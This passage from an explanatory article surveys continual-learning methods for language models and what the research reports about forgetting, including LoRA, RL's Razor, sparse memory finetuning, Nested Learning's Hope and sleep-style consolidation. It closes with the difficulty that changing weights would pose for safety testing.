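$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ and $A$ have an inner dimension of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way, and that each adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but while it is in place it can affect answers on any subject, so the model can still forget.

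| Source of new information | Changes weights? | What the model can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | No | The new information, once the text is gone |
| External memory | No | Details missing from the notes |
| LoRA | Adds a trained change to frozen weights | Old abilities, while the adapter is in use |
| Full fine-tuning or further training | Yes | Old abilities |

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field now treats continual learning largely as a problem of managing context. This approach makes sense for a user's preferences or a recent news story, but it is less obvious how an agent could look up a skill, such as better judgement about code, when needed.

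### Does scale solve the problem?

The strongest objection to brain-inspired methods is that large models may not need them. In 2021, Vinay Ramasesh, Aitor Lewkowycz and Ethan Dyer found that large pretrained networks forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, and that the advantage grew with the size of both the model and its pretraining data. In the larger models, the activity patterns for different classes also overlapped less. Making models and their pretraining data larger may therefore provide some of the benefit of the fly's sparse code, even if no one designs the models to imitate it.

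The evidence on language models is less consistent. In 2023, Yun Luo and colleagues tested models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found that ordinary fine-tuning on a series of tasks made the larger ones forget more, possibly because they started with more ability.

The training method also matters. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it tries its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on maths, chemistry questions or using software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can.

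Researchers tried dozens of settings for each method to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. With reinforcement learning, old abilities hardly changed as performance on the new task rose. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance only by losing old abilities, and in maths even a small gain came with a sharp loss.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task, measured by the KL divergence:

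$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ before and after training. Suppose a model gives a question's two correct answers, A and B, probabilities of 40% and 10%, and gives wrong answers the other 50%. Training should reduce the wrong answers to 1%. The smallest change that does this keeps A four times as likely as B and has a divergence of 1.6. If every training example gives B as the answer, B might rise to 98% while A falls to 1%. The model is right just as often, but the divergence is 3.2.

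Reinforcement learning tends to change a model's behaviour less than supervised fine-tuning does because it works with answers the model already gives. A curve based on how far the model diverged from its original behaviour explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. In the image network, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the labels to keep this divergence as small as possible. The small change in behaviour is therefore what protects old abilities, and reinforcement learning is one way to achieve it.

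This helps when teaching a model skills it already partly has, but much less when teaching it new facts. A model guessing an unfamiliar phone number will almost never produce the right digits, so there is rarely a correct answer to reward. The language-model experiments also taught one new task at a time, so they do not show what happens after a long series of tasks.

### Changing a few memory slots

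A method from Meta has its best evidence in learning new facts. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) took a 1.3-billion-parameter language model and replaced one of its 22 feedforward layers, which process each token separately, with a memory layer of a million slots. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model uses it, and a value, which holds its content. For each token, four lookups each select the 32 slots whose keys match best and combine their values.

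The model learns a new fact as follows:

1. Write the fact in 64 different ways and run these sentences through the model.
2. Count how often each memory slot is used.
3. Give a high score to slots that these sentences use often but ordinary text rarely uses.
4. Update the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

The score comes from TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words that distinguish one document from others:

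$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{b_i+1}.$$

$c_i$ is the number of times the new sentences use slot $i$, and $b_i$ is how many of the $|B| = 1{,}000$ batches of ordinary text use it. Suppose the new sentences use two slots equally often, but 900 of the ordinary batches use the first slot and 10 use the second. The second slot's score is about 43 times as high. The first probably stores something general, such as grammar, that the model needs for other subjects.

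The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on a separate set of general questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. Sparse updates taught the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. In a second test, the model learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia. All three methods could reach the same accuracy on questions about the passages, but sparse updates again caused much less forgetting.

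The ablations show that a memory layer is not enough by itself. Updating every slot that the new sentences used caused more forgetting, and so did choosing the most-used slots without checking whether ordinary text used them too. Which weights change therefore matters as well as how many, which fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that the sparsity of an update does not reliably predict forgetting.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affected forgetting here. Sparse updates caused less forgetting than the other methods even when all of them used a version of Adam, and less still with plain gradient steps. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that Adam interferes with sparse learning.

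Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues built the method from existing memory layers and a search formula, and do not present it as inspired by neuroscience. They compare its protection of important weights to elastic weight consolidation. Its resemblance to the fly's circuit, which also has many units and changes few synapses at a time, is visible only in hindsight. It is closer to Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory, whose addresses and contents correspond to the method's keys and values. The method also checks which slots older knowledge depends on, which neither the fly's circuit nor Kanerva's memory does.

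The test has important gaps because it omits replay and covers only facts, which a deployed model could often look up instead. The original model also had its memory layer from the start of training, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that are already trained. It again reports rapid learning with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and severely damaged mathematical reasoning.

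### Parts that update at different rates

Google's Nested Learning instead protects old knowledge by letting parts of a model change at different rates, an idea also found in the fly's compartments and in FlyGCL. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares current language models to a person who cannot form new long-term memories. Such a model can use the text in front of it and what it learned before release, but it has no form of memory between the two.

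Their solution is a chain of feedforward blocks, each with its own schedule. Block $\ell$ collects gradients over $C_\ell$ tokens and then changes its weights in one step:

$$\theta_\ell \leftarrow \theta_\ell - \eta_\ell \sum_{t=1}^{C_\ell} g_{\ell,t},$$

where $g_{\ell,t}$ is the gradient from token $t$ and $\eta_\ell$ is the learning rate. Over 8,192 tokens, a block that updates every 512 tokens changes 16 times, while one that updates every 8,192 changes once. If the fast block overwrites something useful, a slower block may still hold it. The full model, Hope, combines this chain with a component that learns how to change its own weights as it reads.

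For the main tests of forgetting, the researchers converted Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters by giving their existing blocks different schedules, then training the models on another 15 billion tokens. The models then learned to sort text into categories that were introduced over time, including 150 kinds of customer request in one dataset. Hope was more accurate than learning from context alone, elastic weight consolidation, and a method that uses a separate classifier to narrow down the categories.

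In a second test, the models learned to translate two languages they had not been trained on, Manchu and Kalamang. When learning the languages one after the other, a model that relied only on its context lost almost everything it had gained. Hope retained more with each extra memory level, and with three it nearly matched the context-only model's results from learning each language separately.

The extra levels also give the model more memory, so some of the improvement may come from that memory rather than from the levels' different speeds. Adding the same number of blocks, all updating at a single speed, would separate the two effects. On long documents, performance fell when the slowest block updated more often, which is some evidence that speed matters.

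The published component ablation measures general language ability, not forgetting. Removing the multi-speed chain, the part most closely tied to the brain analogy, lowered average accuracy on reasoning questions from 58.1% to 57.3%. Removing one part of the self-modifying component had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 55.1%.

The paper explicitly cites brain waves of different frequencies and the gradual stabilisation of memories as inspiration from neuroscience. But the frequency of a brain wave describes a rhythm in neural activity, not how often synapses change. Benna and Fusi's multi-speed synapses are a closer biological parallel.

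### Sleep as a way to update weights

Hope's slower blocks can still lose old knowledge when their turn to update comes. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, add a separate phase in which the model takes in no new data and transfers recent learning to slower parts. They took the idea directly from human sleep. The first stage corresponds to deep sleep and the second to dreaming:

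1. Before a fast block changes, calculate its new weights but do not apply them yet.
2. Add a small set of trainable weights to the next slower block.
3. Train only these added weights, so that the model with the new fast block behaves like the model before the change. The training text comes from the model itself.
4. Apply the change to the fast block and clear the extra weights it gained in earlier sleeps.
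5. Generate practice text about recent material, using randomly chosen extra parts of the network to mix in unrelated knowledge, and reward the model for text that improves its performance after training.

The third step is a form of generative replay. The method also avoids much of the conflict between old and new knowledge by freezing the older weights and adding new ones for each transfer. However, the slower blocks keep growing until the next transfer clears them.

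The clearest numbers come from an experiment that *Discovery by Dreaming* cites, in which models read passages and later answered questions about them without access to the text. The second column shows results for 200 passages learned in a single run.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
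| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| The same, without unrelated knowledge | 48.0% | 44.7% |
| The same, without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training material, already provided most of the benefit of dreaming. The full sleep method beats SEAL by two to three points. Mixing in unrelated knowledge, the most dreamlike feature, accounts for 0.9 and 1.5 points. This table also measures how well the model learned, not what it forgot. The evidence on forgetting comes from the same kinds of tests as Hope's, where more rounds of consolidation again helped the model retain both languages.

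Other recent papers describe different ways to move context into weights. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, which compares the context to the hippocampus, turns each day's conversations into training data overnight. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) trains a model to choose which of its layers to update for each new text, with a reward that counts both what it learns and what it forgets. *Cortex* (2026) has the model rehearse how it might use a text later, then trains that behaviour into its feedforward layers. In most settings, it achieved the best available balance between learning and retention. The paper leaves continual learning across different tasks, the hardest part of the problem, to future work.

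### What works at the scale of leading models?

Context and external memory already work in leading commercial models. OpenAI designed its latest memory system for hundreds of millions of users and histories that span years. The evidence for methods that change a model's weights comes from much smaller models.

| Method | Where the idea came from | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, in *RL's Razor* | Standard machine learning | 3 billion parameters |
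| Sparse memory updates, in Meta's original tests | Memory layers and document search | 1.3 billion |
| Hope | Neuroscience and machine learning | 8 billion |
| Sleep | Human sleep and machine learning | 8 billion |

A larger model might need these methods less if its representations overlap less, or it might benefit from them more if it has more abilities to protect. We can't tell which from the small-scale results. A convincing test would update a leading model hundreds of times, check a wide range of old abilities after each update, and compare these methods with replay and a good external memory.

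Learning during deployment would also make safety testing harder. A government institute that tests a model for dangerous capabilities currently examines a fixed set of weights, so its results apply until the next release. If the weights changed every night, the results could be out of date within a day. If each user had a separate copy, testers would need a way to check millions of slightly different models.
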